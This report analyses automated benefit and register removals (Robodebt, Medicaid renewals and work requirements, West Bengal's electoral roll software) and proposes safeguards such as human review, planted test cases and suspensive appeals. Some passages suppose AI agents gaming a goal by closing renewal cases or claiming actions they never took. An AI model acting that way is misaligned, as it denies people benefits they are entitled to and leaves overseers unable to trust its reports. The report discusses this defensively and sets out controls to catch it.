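If wrongly removing someone is nine times as harmful as wrongly keeping them on, the office should be more than 90 per cent sure that a person is ineligible before removing them. In the first rollout of the British Child Benefit match, about 39 per cent of the suspicions were correct. At that rate, stopping payments on the match alone would make sense only if cutting off an eligible family did less than about two-thirds of the harm of paying an ineligible one. That seems implausible, and the office could in any case investigate further before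 deciding.

The formula helps set the decision rule but does not replace the legal standard of proof. A high share of correct flags is also weak evidence about any one person. If 95 per cent of the residents on a list have left the country, the other 5 per cent still need a way to show that they haven't.

### What counts as missing evidence

A missing record is evidence against a person's entitlement only if an entitled person would probably have that record. The permanent resident who rents a room from her cousin, for example, has no electricity account. Suppose that 98 per cent of subtenants who have left have no account, and that 95 per cent of those who are still there have none either. If the registry initially put the chance that she had left at 20 per cent, the missing account should raise it only to about 20.5 per cent.

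Missing wages can be much stronger evidence of emigration. If 95 per cent of employees who emigrate disappear from the payroll data, compared with 5 per cent of those who stay, the same 20 per cent suspicion that she has emigrated rises to about 83 per cent. That would justify a call to the bakery where she works, which might reveal that the bakery misspelt her surname.

A rule should therefore list the records whose absence counts, and for whom. It should also distinguish a record that does not exist from a failed search and from a document too old to find. Robodebt made recipients responsible for all three. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended bringing back a six-year limit on recovering benefit debts, which would at least mean fewer people have to find very old payslips.

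### Keeping the loss in proportion

The rule should set the person's loss according to what they did and what it cost. For money, this is fairly simple. The office reclaims the overpayment and adds a penalty only if it has proved intent. The Royal Commission also recommended that staff consider hardship and generally not recover a debt while the person is disputing it.

Legal status is harder to reduce by degrees, because a person either holds a residence permit or does not. The office can still take a smaller step, such as correcting the address or charging a small fee when a resident failed to report a move, and leave the permit in place. Smaller losses also require less proof under the formula above, because W is lower. An office that is 60 per cent sure might reasonably ask for a document, but it should not end a permit.

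Strict rules are cheap to administer, treat people alike, and leave less room for favouritism or for fraudsters to exploit a lenient official. An office can keep most of these advantages by writing the proportionate steps into the rule, as the childcare formula of 90 per cent of proven costs does.

### Checking the rule against the statute

Someone outside the project should compare every step of the rule with the law before anyone runs it. They can do this by writing the legal provision that permits each step next to it. For Robodebt, they would have found no provision for the step "divide the yearly income by 26".

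The Royal Commission recommended that new budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that any legal advice on this be included when the proposal goes to other agencies and ministers. It also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they did not. The Commission wanted independent experts to be able to examine the business rules and algorithms used in automated government decisions. These measures would make it harder to hide problems, which matters because officials in both Australia and the Netherlands had correct advice and carried on despite it.

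The office should repeat this check for everyone the rule affects whenever a court or tribunal rules against it, even if it accepts the decision in that one case. This safeguard has limits, since in the Dutch example the highest court agreed with the harsh reading for years. An office should therefore ask whether the law permits a milder rule as well as whether it permits the current one.

### Rules that nobody wrote

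Robodebt's averaging was at least an explicit instruction, so anyone who saw it could object. An AI agent that works out how to apply policy text could reach the same result without a written instruction. The policy sentences below are invented, and the misreadings are inferred from the three cases, but an agent could plausibly make each mistake.

| Policy text | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
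| "Use the income received in each fortnight." | It finds only a yearly total and divides it by 26 | A debt based on invented income |
| "The parent must pay a share of the costs." | It finds €200 unpaid and concludes that the parent never qualified | Recovery of the whole year's benefit |
| "Knowingly giving false information is fraud." | It finds two different figures and infers that the person lied | A fraud finding without proof of intent |

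A lawyer reviewing the policy text and a programmer reviewing the code would both find nothing wrong. The agent might also average one person's income and ask the next for payslips, so a complaint about one case would not reveal how it handled the others. Or it might misread the rule the same way every time, as the model did in Simpson, Kozak and Doake's tests.

An agent might also help, because it can read both the statute and the manual and could point out that a step has no legal basis, which a fixed program cannot do. The objection would be useful only if it reached someone able and willing to act on it.

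In a safer design, the agent collects facts and cites the document behind each one, while a fixed program applies a rule that lawyers have approved. If the rule doesn't cover a situation, the agent should stop and pass the case to an official. Once a lawyer has checked the official's answer, it becomes part of the written rule.

Before using the agent, the office can test which rule it follows by giving it pairs of invented files that differ in one respect. In one pair, two people earn A$26,000 a year, one evenly over all 26 fortnights and the other entirely in the 13 before claiming benefit. Both report no income while on benefit. The first has been overpaid and the second has not, so an agent that gives both the same debt is averaging income over the year. A second pair can vary the size of an unpaid contribution, and a third can contrast a typing error with a forged payslip. The office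 should then remove the fortnightly payslips from the first pair and run it again to check that the agent asks for them.

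## Handling notices, deadlines and people who do not reply

In many benefits programmes, people who don't return a form on time lose the benefit without anyone applying the eligibility rules to their case. American officials call this a procedural removal. The office removes them because it hasn't confirmed that they are eligible, not because it has found them ineligible. States have removed millions of people from Medicaid this way, with ordinary software and human clerks.

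### From an automatic check to a closed case

When someone's Medicaid coverage comes up for renewal, the state first searches records it can already access, such as wage data. If these show that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage without the person having to do anything. Otherwise, it sends a form, sets a deadline and closes the case if it records no reply. Someone who still qualifies can lose coverage at any of these steps.

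| Step | What the office does | How an entitled person drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Searches wage and benefit records | Her employer misspelt her surname, or she works for herself |
| Request | Posts a form and a list of documents | The letter goes to an old address, or she cannot read it because of her sight or the language |
| Deadline | Waits, often for 30 days | She is in hospital, or her employer is slow to confirm her hours |
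| Processing | Opens, scans and checks the replies | Her form is still in a pile when the deadline passes |
| Closure | Ends coverage if the system shows no reply | The closure notice goes to the same old address |

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose, using invented rates, that 95 per cent of letters arrive, 90 per cent of recipients understand them, 90 per cent of those find the documents in time, and staff process 95 per cent of the replies before the deadline. Then about 73 per cent of the entitled people who are sent a form keep their benefit. If the automatic check renews 6,000 of 10,000 entitled people and the other 4,000 are sent a form, about 1,080 of them lose their benefit. Raising the number renewed automatically to 8,000 would halve that loss without any change to the letter.

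### The renewals after the pandemic

During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money in return for keeping nearly everyone on Medicaid. That condition ended in March 2023, and states began to recheck the eligibility of more than 90 million people. By September 2024 they had removed at least 25 million, according to the health-policy organisation KFF, and 69 per cent of the removals were for procedural reasons.

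That is roughly 17 million people, but not all of their cases were closed by mistake. Some had found a job with health insurance or moved to another state, and saw no reason to fill in a form. Others still qualified. The states could not say how many belonged to each group, because a closed case looks the same in both groups.

Some of these people should never have received a form. Children qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents do, so federal rules require automatic renewal checks to assess each person separately. But in many states the software assessed the household as a unit. If a mother earned too much for adult coverage but her son still qualified, the system could not renew the whole household, so it sent a form. If she didn't return it, perhaps because she knew she no longer qualified, the system removed her son as well.

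The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, learned that some states were doing this and wrote to every state on 30 August 2023, telling them to check their systems. Three weeks later it announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had found the fault, and that nearly 500,000 children and other people would get their coverage back. The data about these families could have been accurate. Testing the system with one invented household, in which the parent fails and the child passes, would have exposed the error before the renewals began.

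### Arkansas and monthly reporting

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month and to report it. At first they could report only through a website, which closed every night. Anyone who missed three months in a year lost coverage until the next January. By the end of the year more than 18,000 people had lost coverage, and a federal judge stopped the programme in March 2019.

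Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas for a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that more than 95 per cent of the people the policy targeted already met the work requirement or should have been exempt. A third of those subject to it had heard nothing about it, and employment did not rise. Survey answers, unlike case files, cannot show exactly how many of the 18,000 were entitled to stay, but these suggest that the reporting requirement removed far more people than the work rule itself would have.

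### The requirement due in January 2027

President Trump's tax and spending law extends a similar requirement to 42 states and the District of Columbia from 1 January 2027, and it could apply to about 18.5 million adults there (Governing, *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States*, 2026). Supporters want to keep benefits from people who should not have them. The law also makes states renew these adults' coverage every six months instead of every twelve (Kozminski, *CMS Guidance on WFTCL Eligibility Redeterminations*, 2026), so each of them has twice as many chances to lose it. The Urban Institute projects that enrolment will fall by 27 to 55 per cent among adults subject to the requirement, depending on how states carry it out (quoted in Health Management Associates, *Work and Community Engagement and New Section 1115 Guidance Webinar*, 2026).

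People too ill to work are exempt, but the test for this has kept changing. In June CMS required that a condition significantly impair the person. A federal court set that requirement aside on 29 October, but HIVMA's *Medicaid work requirements* (2026) warns that some states may still apply it because they had already prepared to. Most states will let people declare such a condition themselves in 2027. NASDDDS's *Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* says that at the next renewal, however, the state must confirm the condition from existing records or ask for documents. Someone too ill to work in January may therefore face a paperwork deadline in July.

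#### Six months without removals

On 13 November 2026 CMS offered states a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. A state that accepts must still assess who meets the requirement, but it will not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing to meet it. This is close to a shadow run, a trial in which a system makes decisions that staff record and check but do not carry out.

States have until 11 December to decide whether to delay enforcing Medicaid work requirements. By 20 November, four had announced delays, including California and Connecticut (Casolo, 2026, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*). *Announced Delays in Medicaid Work Requirements Enforcement* (Varela Consulting Group, 2026) adds the District of Columbia. By the end of November, about a dozen states had said they would use the extra time, while Iowa had declined it and planned to start on 1 December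 (Mulvihill, 2026, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements*).

California's health department, DHCS (2026), says members must still complete their renewals and answer questions about income, age and residence. Someone who never opens the envelope could therefore lose coverage during the hold harmless period for not responding to these other requests.

#### What the software does

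Most of the checks will run through state eligibility systems built by private contractors. Many of these systems have a history of errors that cut off eligible people, according to Governing. CMS urges states to use reliable data they already have before asking anyone for paperwork, and to test how their systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information. KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law Medicaid Work Requirements* reports that technology companies made pledges in January to support the work.

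This is mainly data matching and fixed rules. Some states already use AI for parts of recertification, but none of these accounts describes an AI agent ending anyone's coverage. California plans to use automation to keep people covered. If its system finds that a person neither meets the requirement nor qualifies for an exemption, a further automatic step will block the removal without action by county staff. The plan still needs federal approval.

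### Telling the ineligible from the silent

Nebraska started in May 2026, seven months early, and its preliminary figures show why an office should count the two groups separately. Mulvihill reports that the state confirmed most people's compliance from wage, payroll and other databases without asking them for anything. More than nine in ten of those due for renewal in July and August qualified. The state denied continued coverage to 533 people, 43 because it found they did not meet the requirement and 490 because they had not sent enough information to show whether they did.

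Nebraska removed 533 people under the work requirement, 490 of them (92 per cent) for missing information. If none of the 490 qualified, Nebraska wrongly removed none of them. If half did, it wrongly removed 245, or 46 per cent of everyone it removed, and if all did, 92 per cent. A report that gave only the total of 533 would leave out this range.

The results for people who did get an answer are not a reliable way to narrow the range, because the other 490 are people the databases could not confirm, and they probably include a larger share who were not working. The figures imply that, among those the state could assess, at least 4,797 people qualified and 43 did not, a pass rate above 99 per cent. The state could learn more about the 490 by phoning or visiting a random 100 of them. If it reached all 100, it could estimate the true share to within about nine percentage points.

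Slow processing may be adding to the losses. Morgan Henderson, an economist at the Hilltop Institute, found about 25 per cent fewer new Medicaid enrolments in Nebraska than expected, although applications had not fallen nearly as much. Henderson suspects that applications are taking longer because staff have more to check. Nebraska hired no extra workers for the change.

Food assistance may offer a warning on a larger scale. The same law tightened SNAP's work requirement, and the number of recipients fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026. In Arizona the number fell by about half, which state officials attribute to their own difficulty applying the new rules.

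### Contacts, notices and deadlines

An office that has searched its own records before writing to someone should search them again before closing the case. The second search should look for signs that the person is alive as well as proof of eligibility. Someone who collected a prescription last week is alive and probably still in the area, even if she has not answered three letters.

Whether contact attempts can fail for different reasons matters more than how many there are. If a letter and a text message each reach 80 per cent of people, and their failures are independent, together they reach 96 per cent. A second letter to the same wrong address adds almost nothing. A reasonable minimum is a letter, a text or email, and a phone call at a different time of day. HIVMA also asks clinics, which can reach people the state cannot, to encourage patients to update their addresses and watch for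 letters. Returned post shows that the address is wrong, so the office should look for a better one and not assume that the person chose not to answer.

The notice should open with what the person will lose, on what date, and the one thing they need to do to prevent it. CMS wants notices to explain what the state has already verified, what is missing and how to get help. Its rule, *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), also requires a notice of noncompliance to explain how to show compliance or an exemption, and how to reapply. The office should add instructions for requesting a hearing.

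A model letter in the Center for Civic Design's *Better Medicaid Letter* (2025) puts much of this into practice. It gives a phone number and a deadline, uses questions such as "What counts as Community Engagement?" as headings, and lists common exemptions. But one exemption is already out of date. The letter exempts parents of children under 6, whereas the national requirement exempts those caring for children under 14. A mother with an eight-year-old might read it and conclude that she had no way to stay covered. Staff should therefore check each notice against the current rule and test it with a few recipients, which HMRC did not do with its 14-page Child Benefit letter.

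The model letter allows 75 days, while the CMS rule allows 30 calendar days after a notice of noncompliance. A short deadline limits wrong payments, but a person may spend much of it waiting for an employer or a doctor. Any reply, even an incomplete one, should stop the clock, however long the deadline is. The software should not close a case while the mailroom holds unopened post from that period.

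### What silence may lead to

An office cannot ignore every failure to reply, because some payments would then continue for years after they should have stopped. Medicaid often pays private health plans a fixed monthly fee for each member, so a state can go on paying for someone who has died or moved away and will never answer a letter. Pension schemes face the same problem with pensioners abroad.

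The cost of continuing to pay people who do not reply depends on how many of them are still entitled. Suppose 1,000 people on a benefit of $600 a month do not reply, and 100 of them have left or died. Paying everyone for two more months while staff visit them wastes $120,000 on those 100, and visits at $50 each cost another $50,000. That is about $190 for each of the 900 entitled people it protects. If 900 had left or died instead, the same policy would cost $11,300 for each of the 100 entitled people. An office that has followed up a sample can estimate the share who are still entitled and set the length of the wait accordingly.

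If someone doesn't reply, an office might eventually be justified in suspending their payments, once the searches and attempts to contact them have failed and a named official has approved the suspension. The office should set the money aside and release it as soon as the person makes contact and shows that they still qualify. When legal status is at stake, a failure to reply should lead only to a visit or further enquiries, because a registry can't withhold a residence permit and make up for the loss later.

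Closing cases automatically looks cheap because the entitled person bears most of the cost. In Medicaid, that cost will grow in January 2027, when coverage for expansion adults will start reaching back only one month before an application. Someone who learns at a pharmacy that their coverage ended three months ago may then have to pay the earlier bills. The renewal system's budget should include those bills alongside postage and visits.

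An AI agent could make the follow-up much cheaper by phoning people, reading their replies and chasing missing documents. It could also make the problem worse, because an agent told to clear overdue renewals can do so by closing them, and agents in tests on medical tasks have claimed to take actions they never took. The program that updates the register should therefore accept a contact attempt only if the phone or mail system has its own record of it. The register should also use separate codes for "found ineligible" and "no reply", and the agent should not have permission to change "no reply" to "found ineligible".

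## Making human review work

An official's approval protects people only if the official has the time, evidence and power to reach a different answer. Agencies often respond to worries about automation by saying that a person makes the final decision. HMRC said this about its Child Benefit suspensions, about 60 per cent of which were wrong. In West Bengal in 2025–2026, thousands of election staff and more than 700 judicial officers, not software alone, decided which voters to remove, and tribunals have since restored tens of thousands of the people they removed.

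### How the software chose its suspects

The Election Commission of India began revising West Bengal's electoral roll in late 2025. According to *SIR and the BJP's Bengal Majority* (Ray, 2026), the state had 76.6 million voters, and its last revision this thorough was in 2002. After door-to-door checks, officials first dropped 5.8 million names, mostly those of people they recorded as dead, moved or absent. The remaining voters could avoid producing documents by showing that they or a relative had been on the 2002 roll.

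Software then compared these family links with a digitised copy of the old roll. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom, found that it reported a "logical discrepancy" in any of five situations:

- the relative's name differed from the entry on the old roll;
- more than six voters claimed the same ancestor;
- a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter;
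- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- the voter's gender did not fit their name.

TaxTMI, a legal news site, puts the upper limit for parents at 50 years. The Commission published no protocol that would settle the matter. Either way, if a woman has seven grandchildren on the roll, all seven could look suspicious.

More basically, the name check could treat two spellings of the same name as a mismatch. Most of the 2002 rolls were on paper in Bengali, and the software converted the names into English before comparing them. Members of the Oraon community usually spell one surname "Xalxo", but The Reporters' Collective found that the software produced "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch. It also reported a mismatch when "Mohammed" had become "Md". On 29 December, two days after the first notices went out, the state's election office admitted "sporadic errors" in converting the old rolls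 into data files. A senior official said nobody knew whether the digitisation was 95 or 60 per cent accurate. The Commission had rejected similar software in the state of Bihar months before, telling the Supreme Court that many of the entries the software flagged as duplicates were not duplicates.

By mid-December the software had flagged 13.1 million people, or 17 per cent of the state's voters.

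The Straits Times (2026) calls the software "AI-based", which is at best partly accurate. The five checks are simple, fixed rules. The steps that read the old pages and converted the names may well have used machine learning, but the Commission has not disclosed its methods. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that an AI agent was involved.

### Signing thousands of notices a day

The Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that local registration officers signed each one "after application of mind". Two of those officers told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 a day. Four people sharing 4,000 notices over eight hours would have less than 30 seconds for each. A senior state official said whether this counted as applying one's mind was "a question of degree".

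Booth-level officers, who know the voters on their streets, could have cleared many of the cases. One estimated that half the people summoned in his area had not needed to come. But another said he had given a notice to everyone on the list, even over a single syllable, because "I will not risk it."

The software also limited what officials could decide. In late January, The Reporters' Collective watched a registration officer open a voter's file and find that the approve button had disappeared. He could still delete the voter or send the file to the district office, where several more people had to approve it. A data-entry operator there was checking 300 to 350 cases a day, or roughly 90 seconds each, using notes she and her colleagues had written because nobody had given them a checklist.

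### Ninety seconds with a judge

In February the Supreme Court had judicial officers take over the disputed cases. According to Verdictum, the Court worked from an estimate that 250 officers, each deciding 250 cases a day, would need 80 days for about five million cases. The Court responded by allowing more officers, but not more time per case. The officers were eventually given 6,006,675 cases.

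We can estimate their workload from three progress reports. NewKerala's *Judicial adjudication completed in one-third of referred SIR cases in Bengal* (2026) reports that 732 officers had finished nearly a third of the cases by 16 March. Millennium Post's *32L 'adjudication' cases resolved, 40% marked 'deleted'* reports 3.2 million cases resolved by 25 March. The work ended on the night of 6 April. For the table, we assume that all 732 officers worked eight hours every day, including weekends.

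| Period | Cases decided | Cases per officer per day | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–25 March | 1.2 million | About 180 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 25 March–6 April | 2.8 million | About 320 | 90 seconds |

The officers had deleted nearly 40 per cent of the voters whose cases they had decided by 25 March. The final totals imply that they deleted about half of the rest. The rate may have risen because harder cases came last rather than because officers rushed, but 90 seconds is very little time to read a family's documents.

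Altogether the officers restored 3,250,592 voters and deleted 2,716,393. Even if every deletion was correct, more than half of the voters they examined had been wrongly suspected. Critics of the review should acknowledge that it did a great deal of good, because without it the state might have deleted six million people instead of 2.7 million.

### What the appeals revealed

Deleted voters could appeal to 19 tribunals, but the Supreme Court ruled that those with pending appeals could not vote in the April state election. Ray calculates that these deletions exceeded the winning margin in 26 of the seats won by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which also governs India. Those seats were too few to change who won the state.

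By 7 August the tribunals had put 75,443 people on the roll and kept 7,339 off it, a success rate of 91 per cent, according to Chatterjee's *Only 2% of 38 lakh appeals against exclusion decided so far*. The headline is slightly wrong, because the 38 lakh (3.8 million) appeals include some from people who wanted others removed. Roy's *Supreme Court orders priority hearing of appeals for inclusion in voters list* reports that deleted voters had filed 2.2 million of the 3.8 million. In November the deleted voters' lawyer put the success rate of their appeals at about 93 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Directs EC To Increase Tribunals, Prioritise Voter Deletion Appeals*.

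These rates probably overstate how many of the 2.7 million deletions were wrong. The first people to get a hearing may have had the best documents or lawyers. In June, for instance, the Supreme Court told a tribunal to hear one deleted advocate's appeal out of turn. Still, nine out of ten of the first cases rechecked were errors, so the review plainly failed some of the people it was meant to protect.

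Most of the others are still waiting. The tribunals had decided 102,231 appeals by mid-September, according to The New Indian Express' *37.18 lakh electoral roll appeals still pending before tribunals, EC tells SC* (2026). At that pace, the deleted voters' appeals alone would take about nine years. On 23 November the Supreme Court ordered more tribunals and told them to hear deleted voters first.

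### Who lost their vote

Muslims make up 27 per cent of West Bengal's population and 34 per cent of everyone deleted. *West Bengal Assembly Election* (Sen, 2026) reports that they made up 65 per cent of the 2.7 million people deleted by judicial officers. Alt News (2026) digitised 1.28 million voter records in six constituencies and found that 42.2 per cent of Muslim voters had been referred to the judicial officers, compared with 3.5 per cent of Hindus. Those six constituencies were not a random sample, but The Wire found the same link between Muslim population and judicial scrutiny across the state. It also found that rejection rates differed sharply between constituencies, which suggests that officers applied different standards.

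One study compares two ways people were removed from the roll in the same three constituencies. The Wire estimates that Muslims made up 69.4 per cent of the deletions that followed judicial scrutiny, but only 35.9 per cent of ordinary deletions for death, absence or moving. The gap therefore arose mainly in the judicial scrutiny process, which began with the software.

A researcher interviewed by Alt News believes someone instructed the software to mark Muslim names, but offers no evidence. The known rules alone could produce much of the gap, since Arabic and Urdu names have many English spellings and larger families more often exceed the limit of six. After controlling for distance from the Bangladeshi border, Ray finds about 15 more of these deletions per 1,000 voters in seats the BJP already held, but this correlation cannot prove intent.

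The Commission says it examined every case carefully, according to the state broadcaster's *EC releases full voter list under judicial review in West Bengal* (2026). In May the Supreme Court upheld the revision as lawful, finding that changes made during the litigation had kept it fair. In that ruling, the court did not assess how often the software or the officers had been wrong.

### From the electoral roll to food and citizenship

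The same judgment held that the Commission may examine citizenship only to decide who can vote, and that a deletion does not "divest the individual of claims of citizenship" (quoted in The Wire, 2026). But when the Commission deletes someone because it doubts their citizenship, it must refer the case to the central government. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Asks ECI To Send To Centre Names Of Persons Deleted* (2026) says the immediate order covers people deleted in Bihar. Anyone the government finds to be a citizen goes back on the roll.

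On 4 June, West Bengal's new government ordered officials to check voters deleted from the electoral roll and take them off the list for subsidised food, according to The Reporters' Collective. The order exempted people who had appealed or applied for citizenship, but it did not require anyone to establish whether a person was a foreigner. A minister announced similar plans for a cash benefit for women.

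The courts have given only limited protection. On 1 July the Calcutta High Court declined to pause the food checks, partly because no affected person had come forward (Das, 2026, *Denial Of Ration Benefits Due To SIR Deletion*). Four weeks later it protected one man who had come forward. The Supreme Court has said that deleted voters remain entitled to certain benefits, but it has left the food dispute to the High Court. It is unclear how many people have lost food, and none of these accounts documents the deportation of a deleted voter.

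### Experiments on human oversight

Experiments can show how well people review a machine's work when they are less rushed than the officials in West Bengal were.

Even experts often follow bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Training does not remove the problem. In a study by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI worked through cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received sound advice.

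Public officials did better in a study of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault showed staff incorrect risk scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides seeing the score, staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records. An official who sees only an agent's summary has no other information to check it against.

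People may also override a machine selectively. In the second of three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce this, but it took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

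Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explaining an AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. In a study with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think first, for example by answering before they saw the AI's suggestion. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they simply received explanations, but they liked the designs less.

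Most of these studies used medical or invented cases, and none tested officials removing people from a register. They suggest that reviewers can catch errors, but an office should measure whether its own reviewers catch them.

### Six conditions and what they cost

| Condition | What the office does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Times careful reviews in a trial and sets a daily maximum from them | More staff or a slower queue |
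| Original evidence | Shows the scanned page, letter or payslip beside the summary | Storage, and reviewers who read the language |
| Power to refuse | Makes keeping someone on the register as easy as removing them | Some ineligible people stay longer |
| No penalty for disagreement | Sets no target for removals or agreement, and asks for reasons either way | Some mistaken overrides, and more writing |
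| A decision before the machine's answer | Hides the recommendation until the reviewer records a view | Longer reviews, which staff may dislike |
| Planted wrong cases | Mixes invented files with wrong recommendations into the queue | A few per cent more work, and staff to write the files |

Enough time for each case is the hardest requirement to meet. At 15 minutes a case, West Bengal's 732 officers would have needed about 256 working days. An office that cannot spare that much time should reduce the number of flagged cases before it shortens the reviews. If the booth-level officer was right that half the summonses in his area were unnecessary, and the same was true elsewhere, correcting the spelling check first could have saved months of review.

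If a review queue contains only flagged files, reviewers can infer the software's recommendation even when it is hidden. The office can mix in ordinary files that the software did not flag. Adding one for every four flagged files would increase the reviewers' work by a quarter, so the office might do this only for removals that end a legal status.

Planted cases are the cheapest way to find out whether the other conditions are working. Airports already use them, inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch. Measuring how often reviewers agree with a machine is not enough, since 99 per cent agreement could mean an excellent machine or inattentive staff. Wrong recommendations from a good system will be rare, and people are bad at spotting rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when these appeared in half of the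 images, but 30 per cent when they appeared in one in a hundred.

Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 32 files a day, and one file in 20 is planted. The team will see 100 planted files in about three days. If it catches 80 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 72 and 88 per cent. If an agent then wrongly recommends 500 removals, reviewers who catch 80 per cent will miss about 100, while reviewers who catch 30 per cent would miss about 350. The planted files must belong to invented people, and the software must block them from reaching the real register. Managers should use the results to fix the workload or the screen before they blame individuals, or staff will learn to spot the planted files instead of the errors.

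The agent also has to work no faster than people can review its files. If each review takes 15 minutes, an agent that prepares 20 removals a minute would keep 300 reviewers busy. An office with only 20 reviewers can check 80 files an hour, so the agent should prepare no more than that and stop when the queue is full. Otherwise managers will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

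## Designing appeals that come before the loss

Even careful reviewers miss some wrongful removals, and then usually only the affected person can object. Whether an appeal helps depends mostly on when it comes. In April to June 2026, British benefit tribunals took 37 weeks on average to close a case and the immigration tribunal took 65, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Suppose the resident who rents a room from her cousin appeals against her "departed" entry and waits 65 weeks for an answer. By then the bakery may have dismissed her and hired someone else. The refusal to renew her driving licence is the only one of the eight effects in her dependency table that certainly would not have happened yet.

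A suspensive appeal keeps the status or benefit in place until someone decides the case. With one, the same delay would cause her some worry, but she would not lose her job.

### Goldberg and Mathews

Two American cases cover most of the arguments about when to hold a hearing. In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified for welfare first discussed the doubt with that person. If a supervisor agreed that the person was ineligible, the recipient got a letter and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The recipient could write to that official but not speak to them. If the official confirmed the decision, payments stopped at once. Only then could the recipient get a full hearing, and they received the missed payments if they won. State rules required the hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, but officials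 did not keep to these limits.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) held that a state had to offer a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare benefits. A person wrongly cut off has nothing to live on while they wait, and having to find food and rent money leaves them less able to fight the decision. The recipient had to receive the reasons in advance, be able to speak in person and question witnesses, and be allowed to bring a lawyer, though the state did not have to provide one. The person deciding had to rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and could not have taken part in the original decision to end benefits. The hearing could be informal, and a state that kept paying benefits until the full hearing did not have to hold an earlier one.

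New York argued that most people don't challenge the loss of their benefits, so stopping payments first saves money and avoids hearings. The majority accepted that the state would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people before their hearings, but thought that prompt hearings could limit the cost. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed, even to people who had committed fraud.

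Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* limited this protection. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. According to the judgment on FindLaw, a state agency sent him a questionnaire in 1972, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought he had recovered. He could send more evidence before the decision, but he could not have a hearing until after the payments stopped. By six votes to two, the justices found this sufficient. They weighed three factors:

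- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will get it wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
- the public interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that because disability benefits did not depend on financial need, a recipient might have savings or other income. It also considered medical reports easier to judge on paper than disputes about whether someone was telling the truth, and said extra hearings would cost money that might otherwise go to deserving claimants. Finally, the majority relied on the fact that anyone who won would receive full back pay. But back pay would not have undone the harm Justice William Brennan described in his dissent. He pointed to indications that the Eldridge family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife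 and their children were sleeping in one bed.

### Applying the Mathews test to an agent

Suppose an office ignores the limits suggested earlier and lets an agent remove 10,000 residence entries a month for people the agent concludes have left the country. If the entry controls a residence permit, the first factor weighs more heavily than it did even in *Goldberg*, because later payment cannot restore a lost year of lawful residence or employment. The second factor also favours a hearing, because the evidence that the resident still lives in her cousin's flat may be the cousin's word and the bakery's records, which are harder to judge from a file than an X-ray.

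The third factor depends on numbers, and this example uses invented ones. It assumes that half of the wrongly removed people appeal, compared with 2 per cent of those correctly removed, since people who have left the country rarely appeal. It also assumes that each hearing costs €500 and that each ineligible person who stays registered during an appeal costs the public €1,500. The last column shows how much harm a suspensive appeal must prevent, for each wrongly removed person who appeals, to justify its cost.

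| Share of removals that are wrong | People wrongly removed each month | Appeals each month | Monthly cost | Break-even harm per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 224 | €410,500 | €16,420 |
| 5% | 500 | 440 | €505,000 | €2,020 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 2,120 | €1,240,000 | €620 |

If the entry controls only a parking permit, and losing it for a few months causes €200 of harm, a later correction is enough at all three error rates. If the entry controls child benefit, and a gap in payments causes €3,000 of harm through debts and late rent, a suspensive appeal is worthwhile at an error rate of 5 per cent but not at 0.5 per cent. If the entry controls a residence permit, a job and health cover, and losing them causes €40,000 of harm, a suspensive appeal is worthwhile at every rate in the table.

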